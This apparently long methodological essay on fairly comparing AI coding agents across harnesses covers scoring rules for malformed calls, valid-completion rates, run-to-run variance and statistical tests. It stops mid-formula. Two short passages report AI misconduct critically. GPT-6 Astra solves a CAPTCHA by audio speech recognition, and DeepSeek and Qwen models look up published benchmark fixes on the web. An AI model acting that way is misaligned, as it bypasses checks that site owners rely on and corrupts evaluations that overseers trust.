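METR now routinely chooses a harness for each model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, describes how staff use a small development set to pick the harness and fix spurious failures, then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set. The candidates include Claude Code and Codex. In the 2026 comparison, neither was significantly better than METR's own harnesses. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in the simple loop and GPT-5 in the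 harness that rates several actions.

A harness can also suit some models by accident. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old system, while the other three showed no significant difference (METR, 2026). On the updated task set, the estimates for GPT-4o and o3 hardly differed between the two systems, so the advantage may have been specific to certain tasks.

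### What published evaluations leave out

METR at least reports its uneven effort. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields. Of the 524 papers on reasoning models whose full text could be checked, only 111 stated whether reasoning was on or off. Readers of the rest can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or a setting the tester never changed.

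The models tested in most papers were also well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The median was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure depends heavily on the test dates, which are missing from most papers. When a date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

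Small omissions can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine nine settings, such as reasoning, tools and prompts, that each preserve 95% of a model's performance. If the losses are independent, 63% remains (0.95⁹). This isn't an estimate for any actual paper, because real settings interact and one can make up for another. The audit also didn't rerun any evaluations, so it can't show how many published conclusions would change.

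### One change that helps several models

Adapting the harness separately to each model is unnecessary if one change helps them all. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested such a change on 169 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the original harness, the model sees the full conversation, and the run ends when the context window is full. The changed harness starts shortening older tool results once the window is half full, keeping the four newest complete and only the beginning and end of the rest. It also prevents a few common command errors and tells the model to try something else if it keeps repeating a failed command.

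Lewis settled the details while working with Qwen3.6 and then froze them. Three other open-weight models got only the basic setup they needed to run. With a small window of 20,480 tokens, they solved this many tasks:

| Model | Original harness | Changed harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 43 | 72 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8 | 32 | 54 | 22 |
| Devstral | 22 | 53 | 31 |
| Nemotron | 16 | 25 | 9 |

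All four models improved, although Nemotron's gain in solved tasks could be due to chance. A tester could avoid unequal tuning by making this change for every model. But the change helped some models more than others, and Qwen3.8's lead over Devstral fell from ten tasks to one.

The result supports only a narrow conclusion. Lewis had developed the settings partly on runs from the same family of benchmarks, and each model attempted each task only once with each version of the harness. The benefit also comes mostly from making a small context window easier to work within. With a window of 262,144 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 102 tasks in the original harness and 101 in the changed one. Anyone able to run the larger window would have gained more from that than from the new harness.

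Other harnesses have also carried over between models. In *MemoHarness* (2026), researchers developed a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex, then ran six other models in the same harness. All six improved on command-line tasks, by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 23.3 for GLM-5. *AutoSaddler* (2026) compares harnesses that three automatic methods built with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 30.0% on an assistant benchmark in the default harness and 35.6% in one of the new ones. Its gains in the other two, to 31.4% and 30.2%, were within the variation between runs.

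But a change that helps one model can harm another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared general and specialised harnesses using data from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. On a benchmark of scientific programming, a harness that has the model debug its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, switching to a specialised harness helped some models and hurt others. Before adopting a change for all the models in a comparison, a tester should therefore try it on practice tasks with each one, including those that seemed to work well without it.

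## Deciding which failures count against the model

Some runs fail even in a well-adapted harness, and the tester has to decide how to score them. This decision matters most for malformed calls, because the model may have chosen the right action but written the call incorrectly.

### Three rules for a malformed call

A harness can end the run at the first malformed call, return the error so the model can try again, or repair the call silently. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 255 bug reports in which a particular model response triggered the failure. Among reports where the model supplied an argument value that the harness couldn't handle, 11 of the 12 about LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, described a crash. For Google's Gemini-CLI, which often returns the error to the model, the most common outcome was a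 loop of failed retries (13 of 29 reports). These counts show that the same kind of mistake has different consequences in different harnesses, but not how often retrying helps, because users rarely report a retry that worked.

The choice of rule can change which model wins. Let *s* be the number of tasks a model would solve if the harness understood every call. Let *b* be the number of those tasks in which the model writes a malformed call, and *c* the number in which it then corrects the call after an error message. For two invented models and 100 tasks, the scores are these:

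| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable if every call is understood (*s*) | 66 | 72 |
| Of these, with a malformed call (*b*) | 30 | 22 |
| Of these, corrected after an error (*c*) | 27 | 2 |
| Score if the run ends (*s* − *b*) | 36 | 50 |
| Score if the error comes back (*s* − *b* + *c*) | 63 | 52 |
| Score after perfect silent repair (*s*) | 66 | 72 |

Model B leads by 14 tasks under the first rule, Model A leads by 11 under the second, and Model B leads by 6 under the third. Model B is better at the tasks themselves and writes fewer malformed calls, but it almost never recovers after writing one.

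Ending the run suits a system that gives the model no second chance, such as one that passes its call straight to another program. Returning the error suits a comparison of agents in ordinary use, because the normal agent loop also returns errors. Silent repair suits a tester who wants to compare only skill at the task, or who will use the models in a harness that repairs calls.

With the second or third rule, the tester should also report how often the first attempt was valid. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports that, after repairs to the generated software, the model families' average scores were less than a point apart. But the share of first attempts that passed the test of Docker, a tool for packaging software, rose from 19% to 75% between two generations of models. Anyone supervising the repairs would notice that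 difference.

### What silent repair can hide

A repair can change what a call means. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends repairing a malformed call only when there is only one way to read it. In the invoice edit, a missing final brace leaves little doubt about the intended call. If `newText` is missing, however, the call could be meant to delete the old text, or the replacement could have been left out by mistake. A harness that guesses between the two does part of the model's task.

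More lenient parsing can also lower a score. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a model labelled claims as true or false, and a strict parser rejected 3,599 of its answers, nearly all of which contained a readable label inside a longer text. Accepting those labels raised accuracy on one group of false claims from 47.8% to 72.6%, but lowered average accuracy on a set of true claims from 79.1% to 71.5%. Accuracy could fall only because the strict score hadn't counted every rejected answer as wrong. Testers therefore have to state how the parser reads calls and how they treat the ones it can't read.

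The parser can also misclassify an error. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tries a series of call formats on each response and, if none fits, records a skipped call.

*Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a test of small models, handles this better. It reports how often the whole response is valid JSON, how often the parser can recover valid JSON from it, and the success rate with and without a ban on extra fields. All of these figures come from the same stored responses, so the tester doesn't have to run the models again. This works for single calls, but in a longer run a repaired call would have led to a different next step, so the tester has to run the tasks again under each rule.

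### Whether the error message is usable

Returning an error gives the model a fair chance only if it can act on the message. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models play 50 text games in which a program rejected invalid actions. When the error message gave the location of the mistake, the value found there and the allowed alternatives, the models' win rates were 42 and 44 percentage points higher than with raw error messages. Most of the gain came from listing the alternatives, and the other two details hardly helped without them.

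Stronger models need less help correcting their own malformed calls. Xu and Wu (2026) tested five OpenAI models on seven kinds of failure in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. After a call with a missing field, the models recovered in 86% to 88% of runs regardless of the error message, even when it was only "Operation failed." The model could see its own call and work out what was missing.

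The wording mattered much more when the cause lay outside the call. In one group of tasks, the agent's login had expired, and it could log in again with a tool it had already used. Xu and Wu measured how often the models completed the task with three messages, in percent:

| Error message | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 76 | 75 | 82 |
| Cause, and a command to run in a terminal | 58 | 6 | 45 |
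| Cause, and the name of the login tool | 85 | 75 | 84 |

The agents had no terminal, so they couldn't run the command. GPT-6 Astra usually stopped, and in most of those runs it left the repair to the user. The two models in the table did equally well with the plain message, but GPT-6 Astra fell 52 points behind with the terminal command. It's reasonable to hold part of this against GPT-6 Astra, because the login tool was on its list of tools. But someone who saw only the second row would wrongly conclude that it can't recover from an expired login.

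Even the same error message can affect a model differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this with 13 open models. The right response to a temporary error was to repeat the call, but when the error was left in the tool result, where harnesses normally put it, five of six mid-sized models did so in at most 37% of cases. They then kept the failed call in the history and added a user message that restated the error and advised the model what to do. On a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, and the best placement varied between models. Where a harness puts errors can therefore favour some models over others.

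### Runs that the harness ended or left hanging

In some runs, the model gets no useful sign of an error. Li and colleagues looked for such cases in the 6,204 runs behind their score table. They first examined ten pairs of runs closely, each with the same model and task in OpenHands and in Pi, and found 192 points at which the model received a sign that something had gone wrong. The model diagnosed the problem or made a targeted fix at 133 of these points, and this worked 116 times. Ten pairs are a small sample, but they suggest that these models can usually fix the errors they are shown.

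By default, OpenHands can end a run once the same action has caused an error three times, according to its *Agent Stuck Detector*. This rule ended 55 of Li and colleagues' runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi K3 had repeated an edit call without its required content. Those 48 were about one in six of Kimi's 282 runs in OpenHands. In a task about a payments system, Kimi finished its design and then sent the same incomplete edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

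These failures count against Kimi to some extent, because it had several attempts and the other four models together accounted for only seven of the 55 runs. But the zeros don't show what Kimi would have done after a clear warning, because the harness ended the runs without giving one. OpenRouter documents a more gradual rule for its own agent software, which by default notes a repeated call at the second repeat, blocks it at the third and ends the run at the sixth. Under such a rule, Kimi might have recovered or wasted three more calls.

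Pi's shell, by contrast, has no default time limit, so 34 runs hung in a final command and the model received no error before the task's deadline.

Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In both Pi and openJiuwen, it sent the image editor GIMP a script without the command that closes the program, so GIMP waited indefinitely for more input. In Pi, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and scored 0.

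In openJiuwen, Kimi's first two attempts crashed, so it simplified its script. The third attempt hung as in Pi, but the shell stopped it after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing closing command, found that GIMP had already saved the image, and checked it pixel by pixel. The run took 11 minutes and scored 1.

Li and colleagues correctly conclude that the failure in Pi is not evidence that Kimi can't recover, although Kimi was also lucky that the hung command had already saved the image. The failure is still evidence about how well Kimi works as an agent in Pi, since GPT-6 Astra often avoided such hangs by setting its own time limits.

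Other defaults affect scores in the same way. When a response hits the output limit, Pi ends the run, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs, and 48 of them scored above zero. The table also counts provider faults as failures if the harness couldn't recover from them. On Terminal-Bench 4, broken connections cut off responses in 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in Pi. If all 25 failed, Kimi solved 7 of the other 37 tasks, or 19%, compared with the 11% in the table.

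A model can even behave better in a run that fails. In one task, GPT-6 Astra reached a web page that required visitors to prove they were human. In Pi and DeepSeek Harness, it asked the user to complete the check and scored 0. It also asked the user in openJiuwen, but that harness automatically prompted it to continue, so it used speech recognition to solve the audio version of the check and scored 1. A company that doesn't want its agents to get around such checks should count the first two runs as successes and the openJiuwen run as a failure.

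### Counting only valid completions

A tester can separate these problems from wrong answers by recording how each run ended. The Shanghai AI Laboratory study *When Agents Fail*, by Zhang and colleagues, does this for four models in four harnesses: OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi and DeepAgents. It covers six benchmarks with four runs per task, although one model couldn't be tested on two that need image input. The researchers matched tool permissions and resource limits but kept each harness's own prompts, retries and stopping rules.

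For each run *i*, let *Nᵢ* be 1 if the run ended normally and *Vᵢ* be 1 if it handed over something that the grader could score. The run is a valid completion if both are 1, so *Uᵢ* = *NᵢVᵢ*. Whether the answer is correct plays no part in this. If *Sᵢ* is the official score of the run, between 0 and 1, then over *n* runs

valid completion rate = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* *Uᵢ*, and joint score *J* = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* *UᵢSᵢ*.

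The joint score is the valid completion rate multiplied by the average score of the valid completions, so a run that ended abnormally gets no credit, even if its work was correct.

The two ways of scoring put two harnesses in a different order for the model MiniMax M3. The tasks were SWE-bench-45, the 45 repairs in SWE-bench Verified that should take an experienced developer at least an hour. Converted from percentages into runs, the results were:

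| MiniMax M3 on SWE-bench-45 | DeepAgents | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 180 | 180 |
| Valid completions | 86 | 127 |
| Repairs solved, official score | 56 (31.1%) | 55 (30.6%) |
| Repairs solved in a valid completion, joint score | 46 (25.6%) | 55 (30.6%) |

DeepAgents is ahead by one run in the official score and behind by nine in the joint score. The difference comes from ten runs that ended abnormally after MiniMax had fixed the problem. The joint score is the better guide for an automatic system that discards the results of crashed runs, but a developer who looks at the changed files after a crash can still use those ten repairs.

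Invalid runs have to stay in the denominator. If we dropped them, MiniMax's solve rate would be 53% in DeepAgents (46 of 86) and 43% in Codex CLI (55 of 127), and DeepAgents would look clearly better because more than half of its runs had been excluded.

Across all six benchmarks, the joint score was lower than the official score in 35 of 72 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and equal to it in the other 37. The overall order of the four harnesses was the same under both scores. The choice of score therefore matters mainly for close comparisons like MiniMax's, or where many runs end badly.

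The valid completion rate can also help locate a fault. AgentSkillOS requires agents to leave a file in a stated place. MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI averaged only 36 out of 100 across all its runs, but about 95 in the 37% that were valid completions. MiniMax could evidently do these tasks, so the first things to examine are how its runs ended and where it put the files.

But the rate can't show whether the model or the harness caused the failures. On SWE-bench-45, Kimi K2.7 completed 39% of its runs validly in Codex CLI and 95% in OpenCode. A general fault in Codex CLI wouldn't explain this gap, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed more of its runs there (98%) than in OpenCode (89%).

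### Runs that end normally and achieve little

A high rate of valid completion doesn't mean that the agent did much. ClawMark tests agents on office work that stretches over several simulated days, and gives partial credit. Kimi K2.7 had these results:

| Harness | Valid completions | Average score (0–100) | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 | 3.2 million |
| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 | 9.7 million |
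| Codex CLI | 100% | 12.0 | 0.17 million |
| Pi | 99.3% | 11.9 | 0.06 million |

The two harnesses whose runs most often ended normally had by far the lowest scores. On this benchmark every run gets a score, so a run counts as valid whenever it ends normally, however little the agent has done. The joint score can't reveal this problem either, because it counts almost all of the points those runs earned.

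Both Codex CLI and Pi can work for these tasks, since the other two models scored between 53 and 63 in them. Kimi used so few tokens there that it must have stopped very early. Counting only the best of its four attempts at each task raised its average by less than 0.3 points, so its attempts at a task almost always earned the same score. That would make sense if Kimi changed almost nothing and received its 12 points for requirements that were already met at the start.

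To find a possible cause, Zhang and colleagues used a script to search for responses in which Kimi's reasoning announced an action but which contained no tool call or visible text. This happened in 40.5% of runs in Pi and 6.8% in Codex CLI, and never in the other two harnesses. In nearly all cases, the harness got no later response in which the model took up the action.

These missing calls are a fault in how Kimi works with Pi, but they can't explain the low scores. Within each harness, runs in which the script found a missing call scored less than 1.3 points below runs in which it found none. Even if every affected run in Pi had scored 1.3 points more, the average would have risen by only about half a point (0.405 × 1.3).

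The script used a narrow definition, so it may have missed related failures. For example, it wouldn't have counted runs where Kimi announced an action in visible text but didn't make the call, which also ends the run in many harnesses. A parser that loses every call is unlikely to be the cause in Pi, because Kimi scored 95.9 on AgentSkillOS there. To find the cause, someone would have to read the last raw response in each short run and replay the same conversations in OpenCode.

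### Four questions about responsibility

People often disagree about whether the model or the harness is to blame, even when they have the same evidence. In the 255 bug reports that Chen and colleagues studied, users complained about the harness or proposed a change to it in 168 cases. Developers merged a change to the harness in 62 cases and explicitly blamed the model in 39. When a user asked for Codex to check whether a file had changed before overwriting it, an OpenAI developer answered that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Four questions make such disagreements easier to settle.

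A failed call should count against the model only if the model was told the contract, meaning everything the harness requires of a call. In one Gemini-CLI report, the model wrote a valid commit message that contained backticks. The harness passed it to the shell, which treated the text between the backticks as a command and removed it. Unless the tool description warned against backticks, this failure counts against the harness.

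Deciding whether a failure counts against the model depends partly on whether it received a usable error message. In a CrewAI report, the model left out the name of the coworker it wanted to ask. The harness ran the tool anyway and returned `'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'`. The omission was the model's mistake, but the error message doesn't name the missing argument.

Whether a failure should count against the model depends partly on whether the model had a chance to recover. Kimi had no chance after its command hung in Pi. A scoring rule can also remove the chance, as the fixed answer key used by Noorain and colleagues did. A statistical model of recovery fitted to those scores gave precise but wrong estimates without any warning.

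To decide whether an error counts against the model, the tester can run the same tasks in a harness with a different tool for the same job, and run other models in the original harness. If the model makes the same error in both harnesses, it should count against the model. If every model makes the error in one harness, that harness needs fixing first.

Kimi K3's edit calls in OpenHands required the content as an argument, and Kimi had several attempts. It received no warning before the run ended. Other models rarely had the problem, and Kimi avoided it in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing. All 48 failures should therefore count in a comparison of agents in OpenHands. In a comparison of programming skill, the tester should list them separately and repeat those tasks with separate tools, because most of the runs ended before Kimi produced anything that could show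 how well it programs.

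## Telling a real difference from run-to-run variation

Even with fair scoring, one model can outscore another by chance. The basic control is to rerun a model on the same tasks without changing the harness or anything else. If an agent's score changes by four points between two such runs, a four-point lead over another agent is weak evidence that it is better.

### Why the same agent gets different scores

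A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. One different token changes the model's input for the rest of the run, so two runs of the same task can diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect by running three models with two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times per combination, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each of the 12 combinations, the highest score was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the lowest.

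At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, which should make every run identical. The scores varied anyway. The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
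| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Rounding can change a token even within one serving engine, because it depends on the hardware and on the other requests the server is handling at the time. In one task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens in two runs at temperature zero and then phrased its next sentence differently. In one run it then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

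Lowering the temperature also changes the agent's performance. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, so a tester who chose temperature zero for repeatability would have measured a much weaker agent, and the results would still have varied from run to run.

A total score hides most run-to-run variation, because some tasks go from failure to success while others go the opposite way. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run in R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, an agent's reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average between runs, but its total score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 3.9 points. Across three rounds, only neighbours with similar scores changed places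 in the ranking of eight agents.

Grading can add variation if a language model does it. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points when two models repeated the whole test, and 0.9 and 0.8 points when a judge regraded the same finished runs.

### What an error bar includes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of chance. The benchmark contains only some of the tasks that it might have contained, and the model might do better or worse on each of them next time. Let *x* be the model's long-run success rate on a task, and *σ*² the variance of a single attempt around that rate. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each, the variance of the score is

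(Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]/*K*) / *n*.

Reruns reduce only the second term. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 with one attempt per task. A second attempt at every task then cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

With one attempt at each of *n* tasks and a score of *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in OpenHands, or 57.1%. The standard error of that score is 6.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 69%.

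This formula assumes that the tasks are independent. For a reading test in which many questions share a text, Miller found that the error was three times as large when he grouped the questions by text. Several repair tasks from one software project could cause the same problem.

Separate error bars are also a poor way to compare two agents that attempted the same tasks. A hard task lowers both scores, and subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task removes this shared effect.

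### Counting the tasks that change outcome

Suppose two runs cover the same *n* tasks. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the first run solves and *c* the number that only the second solves. The scores differ by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome changes, is (*b* + *c*)/*n*.

If the agents are equally good, each of the *b* + *c* tasks is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

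*p* = 2 Σ*ᵢ* C(*b* + *c*, *i*) / 2*ᵇ*⁺*ᶜ*, for *i* from 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tasks from *N*, and any result above 1 counts as 1. Researchers usually call a difference significant if *p* is below 0.05.

For example, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 391 repair tasks in both Claude Code and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. It solved 11 tasks only in Claude Code and 3 only in mini-SWE-agent, so *p* = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364)/2¹⁴ = 0.057. The other 377 tasks had the same outcome in both, so they don't affect *p*. A split of 5 to 0 gives *p* = 0.0625 and a split of 6 to 0 gives *p* = 0.031, so two agents must disagree on at least six tasks before a difference can be significant at the 0.05 level.

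The flip rate also shows how far a score can move by chance. If *N* flips are each equally likely to go either way, the net change has a standard deviation of √*N* tasks. Six flips among 45 tasks therefore typically move the score by about 2.4 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points.

### Seven models, three harnesses and their reruns

Most studies that swap the harness don't measure how much scores vary when the same setup is rerun. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran each model in at least one of them. All seven models attempted the 45 hard repairs of SWE-bench-45, and four also attempted 445 other scorable tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

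The agents had no web access. In earlier runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 runs, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Liu and Han discarded those scores, which would have measured searching as much as programming.

These are the numbers of hard tasks solved, with reruns separated by commas:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
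| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 of 43, 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 of 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |

With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by five tasks in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second. No harness leads throughout. Averaged over the seven models, the largest difference between two harnesses is 1.5 points, and its 95% interval includes zero.

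Liu and Han then compared the flip rates for three kinds of change. For five of the models, they also measured the similarity between the sets of files edited in two runs, where 1 means that both runs edited the same files.

| What changed between two runs | Pairs of runs | Hard tasks that changed outcome (median) | Similarity of edited files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rerun) | 22 | 13% | 0.80 |
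| The harness | 21 | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 70 | 26% | 0.74 |

Swapping the harness therefore flipped about as many results as repeating the run, and swapping the model flipped twice as many. Equal flip rates don't by themselves show that the harnesses are equally good, because reruns flip results in both directions, while a harness swap could flip them all in the same direction. The average differences were near zero, so this is unlikely to be a general pattern, but it can still happen with a particular model.

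The researchers also looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins. With the two Qwen models, two harnesses got different results on a task in both runs in 12 cases. The same harness won both times in 5 of them, and the winner changed in 7. When the researchers compared the two Qwen models in the same way, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. A lasting difference between the models would produce this pattern, but so could chance (*p* = 0.30).

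On the larger set, the percentages solved were these:

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5, 70.3 | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

This set is large enough to support a claim that a difference is small. Liu and Han checked whether the whole 90% interval for each difference lay within 5 points of zero, which it did in 8 of 12 comparisons. A non-significant test would not have been enough, because it may only mean that there were too few tasks. Averaged over the four models, the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent is 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

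The DeepSeek column shows why even a significant result needs a rerun. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, with *p* = 0.024 after correcting for testing three pairs. Across both runs, the gap is 1.8 points and is no longer significant after the same correction.

### Two differences that a rerun doesn't explain

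With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trails the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, likely because it limits each response to 32,000 tokens. The limit cut off the final response in 34 OpenCode runs, and 33 of those runs failed, most without any change to the code. Claude Code had responses cut off in 52 runs, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one of those runs ended with a cut-off response.

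About half of the gap remains if we leave out the tasks on which either agent hit a limit. Liu and Han also raised the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks and ran each task twice. OpenCode then succeeded in 99 of the 146 runs, up from 86. It did better with the larger limit on 18 tasks and worse on 8 (*p* = 0.076), which is consistent with the explanation but not conclusive. Adding Claude Code's prompt to OpenCode had no clear effect on 41 tasks that OpenCode had probably failed because of a cut-off. But the prompt was needed in only 15% of the new runs, because whether a response gets cut off also varies from run to run.

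The other exception is in the opposite direction. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode solved 27 in both runs and mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points for OpenCode. With its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenCode solved three fewer tasks than mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set, OpenCode's lead with V4.1 is under 2 points. This exception is less certain than the first. It is the largest gap among 21 comparisons and comes from only 45 tasks, so luck has probably inflated it.

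*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study that ran five models in all three harnesses. In that version, OpenCode's deficit was the only effect distinguishable from noise. OpenCode's lead appeared when the researchers added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Cost differed much more clearly than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code's average cost per attempt was 1.81 yuan in one run and 2.09 in the other, compared with 0.56 and 0.52 for OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. One reason is that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every query, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But the agent with the shortest instructions isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more than Claude Code and took an average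 of 141 steps, compared with 104. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three harnesses' costs were within 10% of each other.

### Whether Claude and GPT really swap places

Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra once on each of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks. The paired test depends on which tasks each model solved, but the totals alone limit the result. The *p*-value is lowest if the leader solved everything that the other model solved, and highest if the two solved as few of the same tasks as possible:

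| Harness | Claude | GPT | Lowest possible *p* | Highest possible *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | 0.0625 | 0.60 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | 0.008 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 | 0.000004 | 0.016 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands can't be significant. Even in the most favourable case, where the models differ on only five tasks and Claude solves all five, a 5 to 0 split is too small to be significant. GPT's lead in Pi is significant however the solved tasks overlap. Whether the other two results are significant depends on the overlap, which anyone can count because Li and colleagues published their runs.

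Pi is the most extreme of four harnesses, so a stricter test would multiply its *p*-value by four. The result would still be below 0.05 if both models solved at least three of the same tasks, which is very likely given that one solved 38 of 63 and the other 19. None of these tests can detect a fault in the serving path, which could lower one model's score in every run.

There is therefore good evidence that Claude is worse than GPT in one harness, but not that it is better in the other, so we can't conclude that the two models swap places. An interaction only requires the gap between the models to depend on the harness. Claude led by five tasks in one harness and GPT led by 19 in the other, a change of 24 tasks, or 38.1 points. If we treat the four scores as independent, the standard error of this change is 12.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 62.

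That is 3.1 standard errors from zero, and it remains significant after correcting for having picked the largest of six possible changes between the four harnesses. On the other two benchmarks, Claude also does worse relative to GPT with Pi than with OpenHands, by 11.4 and 7.5 points. The evidence that the gap between the two models depends on the harness is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their ranking reverses.

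### Measuring the interaction

The interaction residual measures how much better or worse a pairing does than the averages would predict:

*I*(*m*, *h*) = *S*(*m*, *h*) − model average − harness average + overall average.

Claude solved an average of 27.5 tasks across OpenHands and Pi, the two models averaged 33.5 in OpenHands, and the overall average was 31. If the model and the harness each added a separate effect, Claude would solve 27.5 + 33.5 − 31 = 30 tasks in OpenHands. It solved 36, so the residual is +6. With two models and two harnesses, all four residuals are always the same size, so the others are −6 for Claude in Pi, −6 for GPT in OpenHands and +6 for GPT in Pi.

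A residual from single runs also includes random variation, and it changes if we add or remove a model or harness. Reruns show how large a residual would arise with no interaction. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran model-harness pairings 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the score by 0.0152 in Pi and 0.0055 in OpenCode. The gain in Pi was larger by 0.0097, or 3.3 standard errors. When they tested the same programs on flights from a later year, that difference fell to 0.0023, or 1.3 standard errors. So an interaction that clearly exceeds run-to-run variation on one dataset may not carry over to another.

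With many tasks, models and harnesses, a mixed-effects model estimates all the effects together. In words, the chance of success depends on the model, the harness, their pairing and the difficulty of the task, and some tasks suit particular models or harnesses. In symbols, if *p* is the chance that model *m* in harness *h* solves task *t*, then

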